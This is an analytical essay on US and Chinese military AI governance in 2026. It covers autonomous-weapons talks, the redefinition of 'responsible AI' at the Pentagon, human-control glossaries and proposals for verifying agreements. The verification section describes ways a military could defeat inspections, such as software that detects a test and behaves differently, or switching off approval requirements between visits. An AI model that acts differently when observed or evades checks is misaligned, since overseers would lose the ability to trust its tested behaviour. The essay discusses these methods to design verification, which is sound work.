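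The timing also counts against China. In October 2025 it said that states should agree on the characteristics of LAWS and the scope of regulation before negotiating. Eleven months later the expert group, including China, agreed on a definition by consensus, so the review conference was an obvious moment for China to announce that conditions were ripening. China could reply that the scope was still unsettled and that the agreed definition was much wider than its own, but the second reply would confirm what American critics suspect.

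The next two years should reveal more, because the expert group has to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding text. China could state its preference publicly before Russia or the United States rules anything out.

### Which suspicions fit the record

Chinese suspicions that the United States has worked to keep binding rules off the agenda are correct. It did so under Biden in 2024 and under Trump in 2026. The further charge that American principles are a decoy fits the Biden years better than the present. The Biden administration voted for UN discussions but opposed a mandate to negotiate, while promoting its own declaration. That record is roughly consistent with using principles as a decoy, but also with sincerely preferring voluntary rules. The charge fits the Trump administration less well because it has been more open about its objections, stayed away from the UN's military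 AI talks and stopped promoting the declaration.

The American suspicion is well supported on autonomous weapons, where China is not known to have voted for any of the General Assembly's resolutions. It has less support on military AI in general, where China has backed UN talks that the United States boycotted, although those talks have not required the PLA to change anything.

China's refusals outside the UN are harder to defend. It declined to sign the Political Declaration and two of the three REAIM texts, none of which would have bound its forces. Even if the texts are vague, China could have signed them and kept asking for stronger ones, as Austria has done.

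## Whether national principles last

A Chinese planner who wants to rely on an American principle has to guess whether the next president or defense secretary will keep it. Until 2026 the record was fairly reassuring. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all kept that rule. A 2017 amendment changed only titles and references. In 2023 the Biden administration expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles and a flowchart for officials but, as Breaking Defense reported, no major new limits on weapons. Garamone (2023) wrote in an official account of the rewrite, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core "remains unchanged".

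The five AI principles had a similar history. Trump's first administration adopted them in 2020, Biden's administration kept them, and the 2026 changes came from Trump's second administration.

### A new meaning for "responsible AI"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed a six-page AI strategy. One paragraph, headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", includes the phrase "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The Department of War (2026) rejects models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. The paragraph doesn't mention testing a system, auditing it or switching it off when it behaves in unintended ways, which is most of what the Pentagon had meant by "responsible AI" since 2020.

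For a foreign reader, this may be worse than if Hegseth had abolished the five principles, which everyone would have noticed. American officials can still talk about "responsible AI", and other governments have to work out which meaning they intend.

Hegseth's memo says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. It also tells the department's chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo, so the office could reword the five principles without asking Hegseth again. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive non-statutory requirements, and neither the principles nor Directive 3000.09 is a statute. The memo lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". It does not say whether the board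 may waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon, a power the directive gives to the deputy secretary.

The contract language soon caused a dispute. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in February and March the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic. The company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. No American law bans autonomous weapons as a class, so once suppliers drop their own restrictions, Pentagon policy becomes the main limit beyond the law of armed conflict.

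### The June memorandum and the overdue directive

On 5 June, Trump signed a broader document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review of the directive every year after that. The update has to respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's policy of faster adoption.

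The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December, three months after the deadline. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still treated the update as pending in late July. The 2023 text is the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can say what the new one changes, or whether it exists. The Pentagon cleared the 2012 directive for public release and put it online, so keeping the new one secret would be a change from that practice.

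An update need not weaken the rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring more systems under the directive. But Senator Ruben Gallego raised concerns about the new version, asking Hegseth how it would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces, according to his office.

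Trump also repealed Biden's main order on the subject, the 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25), which had tied the use of AI to protecting human rights, civil liberties and safety. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called the order outdated and said it had burdened the military with "ideological mandates". EPIC, a civil liberties group, replied in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

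The repeal also covers "associated guidance". That presumably includes a framework the Biden White House issued with NSM-25, which forbade agencies to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress had put a softer version in the defense act of December 2024, a statement of US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out such decisions. Trump could not repeal the act on his own, as he could the framework.

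| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human judgment over the use of force | Kept in the 2023 directive; neither 2026 document mentions it |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Kept in the 2023 directive; the new board's power to waive it is unclear |
| "Responsible" principle | Not repealed; NSPM-11 holds commanders accountable, but for civil liberties, privacy and ideological bias |
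| "Equitable" principle | Not repealed; the new documents oppose ideological bias instead of unintended bias |
| "Traceable" principle | Not repealed; no close equivalent in the new documents |
| "Reliable" principle | Not repealed; NSPM-11 uses the same word in a similar sense |
| "Governable" principle | Not repealed; NSPM-11 has "controllable", which requires monitoring and corrective action but no explicit off switch |
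| NSM-25 | Repealed |

The phrase "appropriate human oversight" does occur once in NSPM-11, in a sentence accusing America's competitors of having little regard for it.

Military departments have to work with the old and new policies together. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* cites both Hegseth's strategy and an earlier Pentagon strategy on data and AI as its authority. Officers can therefore still find grounds for applying the five principles, but they can also cite the January memo if they find the principles inconvenient.

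### Principles without enough staff

A principle can also fade because nobody works on it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's 2022 plan for putting responsible AI into practice. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete as of April 2026, and that in February the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts. Officials also told the auditors that weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The GAO's survey included projects for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage.

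The neglect started before Hegseth's memo. The department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024, when Biden was still president, until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI.

Foreign governments would have learned little of this from the directive or the principles. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that the department would not say much about whether any weapon had gone through the senior review. It was still "largely unforthcoming" three years later, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). China can read the American rule but has no good way to tell how often Americans apply it.

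### The Senate's draft law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to remove some of these rules from the Pentagon's control by writing them into law. Its draft of the annual defense act, finished on 10 June, would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and codify the directive's review process. Arms Control Today reports that the text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that aims to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

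The draft would require that people be able to supervise weapons, intervene or stop them, and take manual control if something fails. Weapons would also have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect data on failures and near misses. The draft bans AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it does not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately.

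The draft favors autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* objects that the draft never explains what human judgment would look like. The list of design features partly answers this objection, since an engineer can check whether a drone has a stop command. But the published descriptions of the draft give no limit on how many drones one officer could supervise.

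The draft has two other weaknesses that matter for a rival. It requires weapons to comply with "Department of Defense policy", among other things, and the department can rewrite that policy. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds, so Congress could order tests that the office lacks the staff to run.

The provisions do not appear to have become law by early December. They would have to pass both houses and be signed by the president. A Pentagon memo of 30 November suggests that a related part of the bill, the committee's plan for a command for robotic and autonomous systems, was also unfinished. Hegseth had since announced a command of his own. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials planned to discuss its powers with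 Congress by the end of December. If no legislation came, they wrote, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command could therefore start work before Congress had settled the rules for its weapons.

Congress has already legislated on military AI in other ways. The Institute for Law & AI counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the previous year's defense act, including one that sets up a committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI. Many of the provisions push the department to adopt AI faster.

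### What the PLA has published

No public Chinese equivalent of Directive 3000.09 is known, but the PLA does have binding rules. Under China's Legislation Law, the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, makes regulations that apply only inside the armed forces. Xi signed one on testing and evaluating military equipment that took effect in February 2022. State media published a summary but not the full text, so foreign analysts know that the PLA has rules on testing, but not whether those rules treat machine-learning software differently from other equipment.

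If a secret PLA rule required an officer to approve every strike by a drone swarm, and the commission dropped it next year, foreigners would probably see nothing. They would also see nothing if the commission made the rule stricter, or if the rule had never existed. Because silence is about equally likely in all of these cases, foreigners can infer very little from it about whether such a rule is in force.

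Outsiders can look at other evidence, such as purchasing notices, articles by PLA officers, exercises and exported weapons. This evidence gives a fair idea of what the PLA wants to buy, but not of the rules for using it, since the same drone can operate under strict or loose rules. China's diplomatic positions are easier to follow because it publishes them, which allowed Kania to spot the change between its 2016 and 2018 papers.

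Because the United States is open about its principles, anyone could read that Hegseth had changed the meaning of "responsible AI", and a Chinese officer can fairly take this as proof that American principles do not last. The PLA's rules are secret, so it might have loosened them several times without giving other countries similar proof. It might also have kept them unchanged, since China has had one leader since 2012, but it gets no credit for that abroad while other countries cannot see the rules.

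### How states leave treaties

Governments abandon treaties as well as principles, often because they feel less safe. The difference is mostly in the procedure they have to follow to leave a treaty.

| Commitment | Notice to other countries | Who decides | Recent exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive or principle | None | The department or the president | "Responsible AI" redefined, January 2026 |
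| Presidential memorandum | None | The president | NSM-25, June 2026 |
| American statute | None | Congress, normally with the president | None of those above |
| INF Treaty | Six months | The president, in American practice | United States, August 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Six months, with a conference of members | The president, in American practice | United States, November 2020 |
| 1997 landmine ban | Six months, longer during a war | Parliaments voted in all five countries that left | Five countries, December 2025 to February 2026 |

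No treaty in the table lets other members veto a departure. The INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, let a party leave if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The United States gave notice in February 2019, accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended, so it must have prepared during the notice period.

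When a country leaves a treaty, its allies can lose more than it does. The Open Skies Treaty allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave, which triggered a conference of the members that July. European allies regretted the decision but could not stop it. Russia left in December 2021, and the allies lost their flights over Russia.

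The landmine ban is the most worrying case for supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they left the ban because they decided after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that they might need mines. Their parliaments debated withdrawal in public and their governments gave the UN written reasons, so Russia knew months ahead when each country would be free to lay mines. All five are still parties to the CCW's weaker protocol on mines. Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only after the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead, although the convention has no procedure for suspension.

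Six months' notice of withdrawal might give other countries less time to prepare if the treaty covers AI. A government that leaves a landmine treaty still has to make and lay mines, but one that leaves a treaty on autonomous weapons might already own the drones and have the forbidden software ready to install on the first day. Six months would still be more warning than China had before Hegseth signed his memo.

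### How far a statute would help

If Congress passed the Senate rules, a defense secretary could no longer drop them alone, and a president would need new legislation to repeal them. The human-judgment rule would then be much more durable than it is now. Congress could also require advance notice, which principles do not, by making the Pentagon publish any change to Directive 3000.09 some months before it takes effect.

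A law still depends on the executive obeying it. In the defense act for 2020, Congress required that it be warned 120 days before the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Open Skies Treaty. The Trump administration gave notice without waiting, and Justice Department lawyers later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. That argument would be harder to make against rules on American weapons, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. But Congress rewrites defense law every year and could weaken the rules each time.

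Writing the US principles into a statute would make them much more durable but hardly any more reciprocal, because the statute would give China no rights or duties.

A Chinese law would be less durable than an American one, since China's legislature follows the Party leadership and could repeal it as soon as the leadership changed its mind. Even so, a published, binding rule for the PLA would be an improvement, because other governments could notice if China dropped it.

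## What human control means to each side and whether it can be checked

In March 2026 American diplomats in Geneva rejected the term "human control". Eight months later Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The two American positions are compatible, because involvement is a weaker requirement than control and neither government has explained what the human would have to do.

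Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University thinks this kind of vagueness is risky. AsiaOne reported in September that Jiang wants the two governments to agree on one definition of "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the idea.

### Judgment, control and the UN compromise

"Meaningful human control" began as a campaigners' phrase. The British group Article 36 popularized it in 2013, and some states now argue that international humanitarian law requires such control. Bruun and colleagues interpret that argument as implying that a person makes constant, analytical decisions while the weapon is in use.

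The United States has objected to the word "control" for years. Its 2018 working paper for the GGE on human–machine interaction distinguished judgment over the use of force from manual control of a weapon. A pilot who steers a bomb by hand onto the wrong building has judged poorly despite having complete control. A submarine commander who fires a homing torpedo into waters where only enemy warships are sailing may have judged well, even with almost no control after launch. The Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", covers the commander's decision and allows the required level to vary, from high in a crowded town to low against incoming missiles.

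Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the GGE, tried to combine the two ideas in the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states liked having both words because they saw control and judgment as serving different functions. "Context-appropriate" also kept the flexibility the Americans wanted. India and Israel still had doubts, and asked whether the phrase would apply to a weapon's design as well as its use.

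Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think the law already requires such control. Their argument is easiest to follow in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. China has joined the treaty; the United States has not, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. The treaty doesn't mention control over weapons, but its precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people have to judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, and they can hardly do that without some control over where and when the weapon strikes.

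For the Americans, control is only one way of meeting those duties. They see no reason to call a fast automatic defence unlawful just because nobody approved each shot, if it protects a ship and hits only the incoming threat. The disagreement affects what an accuser would have to prove. If control is a legal duty, China could allege a violation by showing that an American weapon lacked it. If control is guidance, China would also have to show that the attack broke some other rule, for instance by hitting civilians whom the crew should have noticed.

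### What the two glossaries define

The experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue wrote parallel glossaries because they were not sure they used terms the same way. The American one (Brookings, 2024) gained nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026. Its compilers borrowed from government documents where they could, but present no definition as official. The Chinese one is Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Its working group included Zhu Qichao and a colleague from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and two retired senior colonels, so the glossary is probably closer to military thinking than the Foreign Ministry's papers are.

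The American and Chinese teams describe uncrewed systems in almost the same words. Both also want people to be able to shut an AI system down, which the Americans call "governability" and the Chinese call "controllability". According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the experts agreed that AI-enabled weapons should respect the law of war and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". The word "or" allows for both sides' habits, since a person can oversee a weapon without directing it.

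They differ most on "meaningful human control". Jeong and Yeo were mistaken when they wrote, in *Preventing Blind Trust*, that the American side had no such entry. Brookings takes its definition from a paper by Horowitz and Scharre, and it has three parts:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to make sure that the attack is lawful.
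- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

The Chinese experts point out that the phrase came from scholars and is not an official military term. They understand it to mean that humans confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when verifying the target and "before executing a strike". This definition is mainly about when someone makes the decision, while the American one is mainly about how good the decision is. An officer who approves every strike without understanding any of them comes close to meeting the Chinese definition but fails the American one.

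Other entries in the Chinese glossary are more permissive. In the entry on "target confirmation", the AI system checks whether a target is lawful. "Operation authorization" means giving the system authority to decide and act within a defined scope, under human supervision. A PLA officer could cite the entry on "meaningful human control" to insist on approving each strike, or the one on "operation authorization" to let a swarm choose its own targets. The American entries for the same steps come from military doctrine and mostly leave open whether a person or a machine carries them out.

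The two sides also understand "loss of control" differently. For the Americans, it means humans can no longer direct or oversee the system. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) also includes any failure to operate according to the objectives humans intended. Suppose a drone mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol boat while its operator is watching and could still call it back. This is a loss of control under the Chinese definition, but under the American one it is an error in a system that people still control. Officials on a hotline call could therefore disagree about whether there was anything to report.

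Neither of the 2024 glossaries has an entry for a "major military operation" or states how much time a human needs to make a decision. The Americans quote "appropriate levels of human judgment" without explaining the levels, and the Chinese entry on autonomous weapons repeats passages from China's 2022 working paper instead of defining them. Progress on the remaining terms has been slow. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

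### Three systems and one formula

Accounts of the Shenzhen understanding already differ on its scope. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes it as covering military decisions that use AI. Hamza Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in decisions "that SI makes". SI, or super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. Bessent added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Militaries use programs that recommend targets, but whether those programs make decisions is debatable, and an older ship's computer is not super intelligence in any ordinary sense.

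Both militaries would probably find it easiest to accept the narrowest version of human control, in which no major military operation starts without a human involved. This version is worth trying on three systems.

A frigate's crew sets the criteria for a threat, then switches the ship's missile defence to automatic. When six missiles approach, the system fires at all of them in under a minute while an officer watches.

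At noon another officer launches 40 drones to search a stretch of countryside for armoured vehicles. For the next six hours, the drones select and attack vehicles without anyone approving the targets.

At a headquarters, software compares telephone records with video and recommends targets to a third officer, who has 20 seconds to approve or reject each one. At that rate, the officer can decide on 180 targets an hour.

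The table applies the formula and three other standards to these systems. The verdicts are interpretations, since neither government has published any.

| Standard | Missile defence | Drone swarm | Targeting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human involved at the start | Met: the crew switched it on | Met: an officer launched it | Met: an officer approves each strike |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Probably met, and usually exempt from senior review | Possibly met, after senior review | Unclear: a person picks the target, so no autonomous weapon is involved |
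| American glossary | Met if the crew knows what else is in the air | Depends on how well the officer knows the area | Probably not met in 20 seconds |
| Chinese glossary | Not met, because nobody confirms each shot | Not met, for the same reason | Met on paper |

All three systems satisfy the formula. It would rule out something like a computer that detects an attack and starts a war in response, which may be all the two presidents had in mind. Ruling that out would still be worthwhile, but the formula would not affect most of the weapons the diplomats in Geneva have been arguing about.

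The word "major" is hard to apply to the frigate. Nobody would call one ship's defensive fire a major operation, but it could start one if the computer mistakes a Chinese patrol aircraft for a missile. The size of an operation is often clear only afterwards, when it is too late for a human decision.

The word "start" is hard to apply to the swarm. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire at two o'clock, drones with no radio link could still find a column of tanks heading home at three and attack it. An officer lawfully started the operation, but nobody decided to make this attack. The limits on time and area in the UN draft are meant to keep the officer's original decision from going out of date like this.

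Li Qiang, a specialist in military law who wrote the Chinese glossary's entry on loss of control, suggests borrowing two tests that international courts developed to decide when a government is responsible for an armed group abroad. "Overall control" means that the government organizes, coordinates or plans the group's military actions, in addition to paying or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the government gave direct orders for the acts in question. If an AI system takes the place of the armed group, the officer who launched the swarm has overall control, but effective control is doubtful because the order covered a kind of vehicle and not those particular tanks. The comparison helps separate planning an operation from ordering a strike, although a drone, unlike a militia, has no will of its own and cannot share the blame.

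Although the targeting software has the most human steps, it may involve the least human judgment. Jeong and Yeo cite reports that Israeli operators spent as little as 20 seconds checking each target in Gaza suggested by a system called Lavender. They warn that automation bias turns the operator into a "rubber stamp". Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a clear picture shows a tank, but it is not enough to find out whether a phone still belongs to the man the system suggested as a target.

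China's defence ministry seems aware that AI can have too much influence on decisions about war. In March 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Bin, criticized the United States for allowing this and for letting algorithms hold power over life and death, according to a transcript on Tencent's news site. His criticism applies to much more than autonomous weapons. If China held itself to the same standard, it would also have to restrict software that advises PLA commanders, because requiring a human to confirm each strike would not be enough.

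Higher up the chain of command, a human decision can mean even less. In the June 2026 Tsinghua report, Qi Haotian argued that AI at the strategic level involves more than "controlling the button", because militaries are building it into many points of a large system of people and machines (Xiao and colleagues). A president might personally decide whether to retaliate after one program had filtered the radar data, another had estimated the enemy's intentions and a third had drawn up the options. Either government could truthfully say that a human had decided. In the same report, Sun Chenghao considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and suggested going through these systems step by step to find the points where AI is too dangerous.

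### Why inspectors cannot count autonomy

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year to each other's bases. They could pick a missile and count the warheads on it. A country that wanted to cheat had to build, move and hide large objects, which satellites had a fair chance of detecting.

An inspector would learn much less from the swarm, because a single software setting might control whether its drones need an officer's approval before they attack. A technician could turn off that requirement on every drone at once after the inspector leaves, then turn it back on before the next visit.

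Reading the software would help, but inspectors would also need proof that the program they had read was the one running on the drones. If the drones recognize vehicles with a neural network, inspectors would also find millions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary instructions. The inspection would also reveal how the drones navigate without a radio link and which images confuse them. Kahl warned about this exposure, which gives even a military that is keeping its promise a reason to refuse inspection.

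An inspector who understood the software perfectly would still miss most of what the American glossary calls meaningful. The officer at headquarters could spend 20 seconds or 20 minutes on a recommendation from the same program. Whether the officer understood the recommendation and felt free to reject it depends on training, orders and how many targets the commander expects by the evening.

Chinese scholars have the same worry about American weapons. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, an article on AI in American armaments, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argue that AI makes weapons less transparent and harder to control by technical means. Sun lists verification and the lack of trust among the reasons military talks are difficult, and proposes deepening the agreed principles before attempting technical cooperation. That order is a problem because principles become harder to believe as they become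 more detailed, unless somebody can check them.

### Scharre and Lamberth's conditions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of CNAS examine why some attempts to limit weapons have worked and others have failed. They conclude that states are unlikely to agree to ban all military AI but might manage to limit particular uses. Success depends on whether governments want the limit and whether it is feasible.

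Governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, whether because it is cruel, kills indiscriminately or threatens political order. For arms control to be feasible, states need a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, and they must be able to keep their own forces within it and check whether others are doing the same. It also helps if only a few countries have to agree.

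A promise that humans will decide on nuclear launches meets these conditions fairly well. Few leaders want to give up the decision, a mistake would be horrible, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The promise is hard to verify, but a country would gain little by secretly breaking it. The line is clear for the launch decision alone, but much less clear for the software that Qi describes.

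Drone swarms are nearly the opposite case. Armies want them, dozens of countries could build them, and "context-appropriate human control and judgment" does not set a clear limit. A rule that a human must approve every strike would be clearer, but it would also forbid the frigate's automatic defence unless negotiators made an exception, and each exception would make the rule less clear.

Verification matters most when cheating brings an advantage. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections and has not needed them much, because few armies badly want those lasers. An army that expected its enemy to have faster swarms would be less willing to accept an agreement without inspections.

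### What the proposed checks could prove

Scharre and Lamberth suggest several ways around the problem of hidden software. Countries could accept intrusive inspections, restrict physical features that outsiders can see, regulate how systems behave, or restrict the computing power behind them. Later proposals mostly develop one of these ideas.

Limits on visible hardware are the easiest to check. If the United States and China agreed that uncrewed patrol boats would carry no missiles or guns, a photograph could show a mounted gun, and no software update could add one. Inspectors could also confirm that a drone has a radio receiver, without which nobody could recall it. But a receiver does not prove that anyone is using it to control the drone, and small weapons are easy to hide. The main drawback is that a limit on hardware also restricts weapons that people control closely. A navy would have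 to give up even its remotely operated gunboats, because its rival could not be sure they were not autonomous.

Observed tests would reveal more about behaviour. Chinese officers might watch an American swarm find a target, wait for approval and turn back when approval did not come. Qi thinks the two countries might one day share testing practices and some information about the safety of their algorithms, on a limited scale. A successful test would prove that the swarm can attack only with approval, but not that it would follow the same rule in a war. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized an emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly until the test was over. A military could also use software that recognizes a test and behaves differently during it, or install different software afterwards.

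Tamper-evident logs would leave a record of real operations. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version in 2013, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, and the Senate committee's 2026 draft would require American weapons to record how they selected targets, though not to show the record to foreigners. It might work like this:

1. The system records each attack, including what its sensors detected, who approved the attack and when.
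2. A computer turns the record into a short code, its cryptographic fingerprint. Changing one letter of the record would produce a different code.
3. The military keeps the record secret and promptly gives the code to an international body, or to its rival.
4. If there is a dispute, the military releases that one record. Anyone can calculate the code again and see whether it matches.

A match would prove that nobody had altered the record since the military handed over its code. For the targeting software, a series of records could show that an officer had approved strikes every 20 seconds, which no inspection of the weapon would reveal. The Chinese glossary partly supports the idea, since it defines traceability as the ability to record and trace an AI system's data, processing and outputs at every stage. The American traceability principle requires only that the relevant personnel understand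 the system and can audit it.

A fingerprint can show that a log hasn't been changed since it was made, but not that the weapon recorded a genuine approval in the first place. A military could also keep some weapons out of the scheme, and it might refuse to release a record that exposed its sensors. A rival could infer how many attacks the military was making from the number of codes it sent, although the military could hide this by sending dummy codes.

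Most recent technical work on verifying AI agreements concerns large models in data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six approaches, including security features in AI chips, monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. Together these might eventually confirm what thousands of advanced chips are doing without revealing everything about the models, though engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the equipment. These methods could suit an agreement about "super intelligence", and perhaps one about targeting software that runs in a large data centre, but they would miss the swarm, because each drone can carry its program on a small, cheap chip.

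Qi proposes a narrower check for emergencies. When an AI system behaves abnormally, the two governments would only "verify whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real" and whether it is spreading, without trying to settle who was to blame. One government would send the other a short message giving the time, the sector affected, how confident it was about the cause, any signs of deception and what it had done to contain the problem. China could compare some of the information in an American message with its own radar records. It would learn nothing about how much control American officers normally have, but the United States could send the message within an hour and without giving anyone access to its software.

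## What official talks between Washington and Beijing have produced

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which could carry messages of the kind Qi proposed. The agreement is the most concrete result so far of official talks that began in 2024, lapsed for two years and resumed under Trump. It is hard to judge whether the talks have made either government less suspicious, because they often describe the same meeting differently and their militaries have taken little part in the AI discussions.

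### From unofficial talks to Geneva

Experts from the two countries met to discuss AI long before officials did. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) credit the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare the first official meeting on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The experts' essays and glossaries were not binding, which made it easier to be frank but also left officials free to ignore them.

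The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation in Geneva. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Foreign Ministry department that handles relations with the United States led the Chinese delegation, with support from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs does not mention anyone from the PLA or the defence ministry.

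The American delegation called the talks "candid and constructive" and said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no project.

In a later Brookings article, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts, headed by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. The mismatch is probably only part of the explanation. China would have objected to the chip controls whoever it sent. It also wanted the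 talks mainly to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted a specialized channel for managing risk.

It is also unclear how much the delegations said about weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the meeting as focused on military applications. But *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster CCTV (央视新闻), lists the meeting's subjects as the risks of AI and global governance. The Chinese delegation did not include the PLA, so it could hardly have discussed Chinese weapons in detail.

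The two governments held no second round of talks. Geopolitechs found the Trump administration lukewarm about reviving them after it took office in 2025, when negotiations over AI were mostly about chip exports and computing power.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi had more success in Lima in November 2024, at their last meeting before Biden left office, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to both governments, they also favoured a prudent and responsible approach to developing military AI. China had used almost the same phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative a year earlier, so the Americans accepted Chinese wording on this point.

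The presidents did not sign anything, but both governments published the sentence, so either can quote it to the other. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's. They think the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each already wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons. If so, the statement is believable because it required so little of either government, which also makes it weak evidence that dialogue can restrain anyone.

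Little followed from the statement. Neither government explained what human control would require, and Stokes and Remler were still calling for expert talks on the subject in May 2026. But the state broadcaster CCTV News included the statement in its history of US–China talks on AI that October, so Beijing had not quietly dropped it when the US presidency changed hands.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

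The talks resumed because of a civilian AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the new model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and would not be released to the public. Anthropic let selected organizations, none of them Chinese, use Mythos to strengthen their defences. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for efforts to restart the talks.

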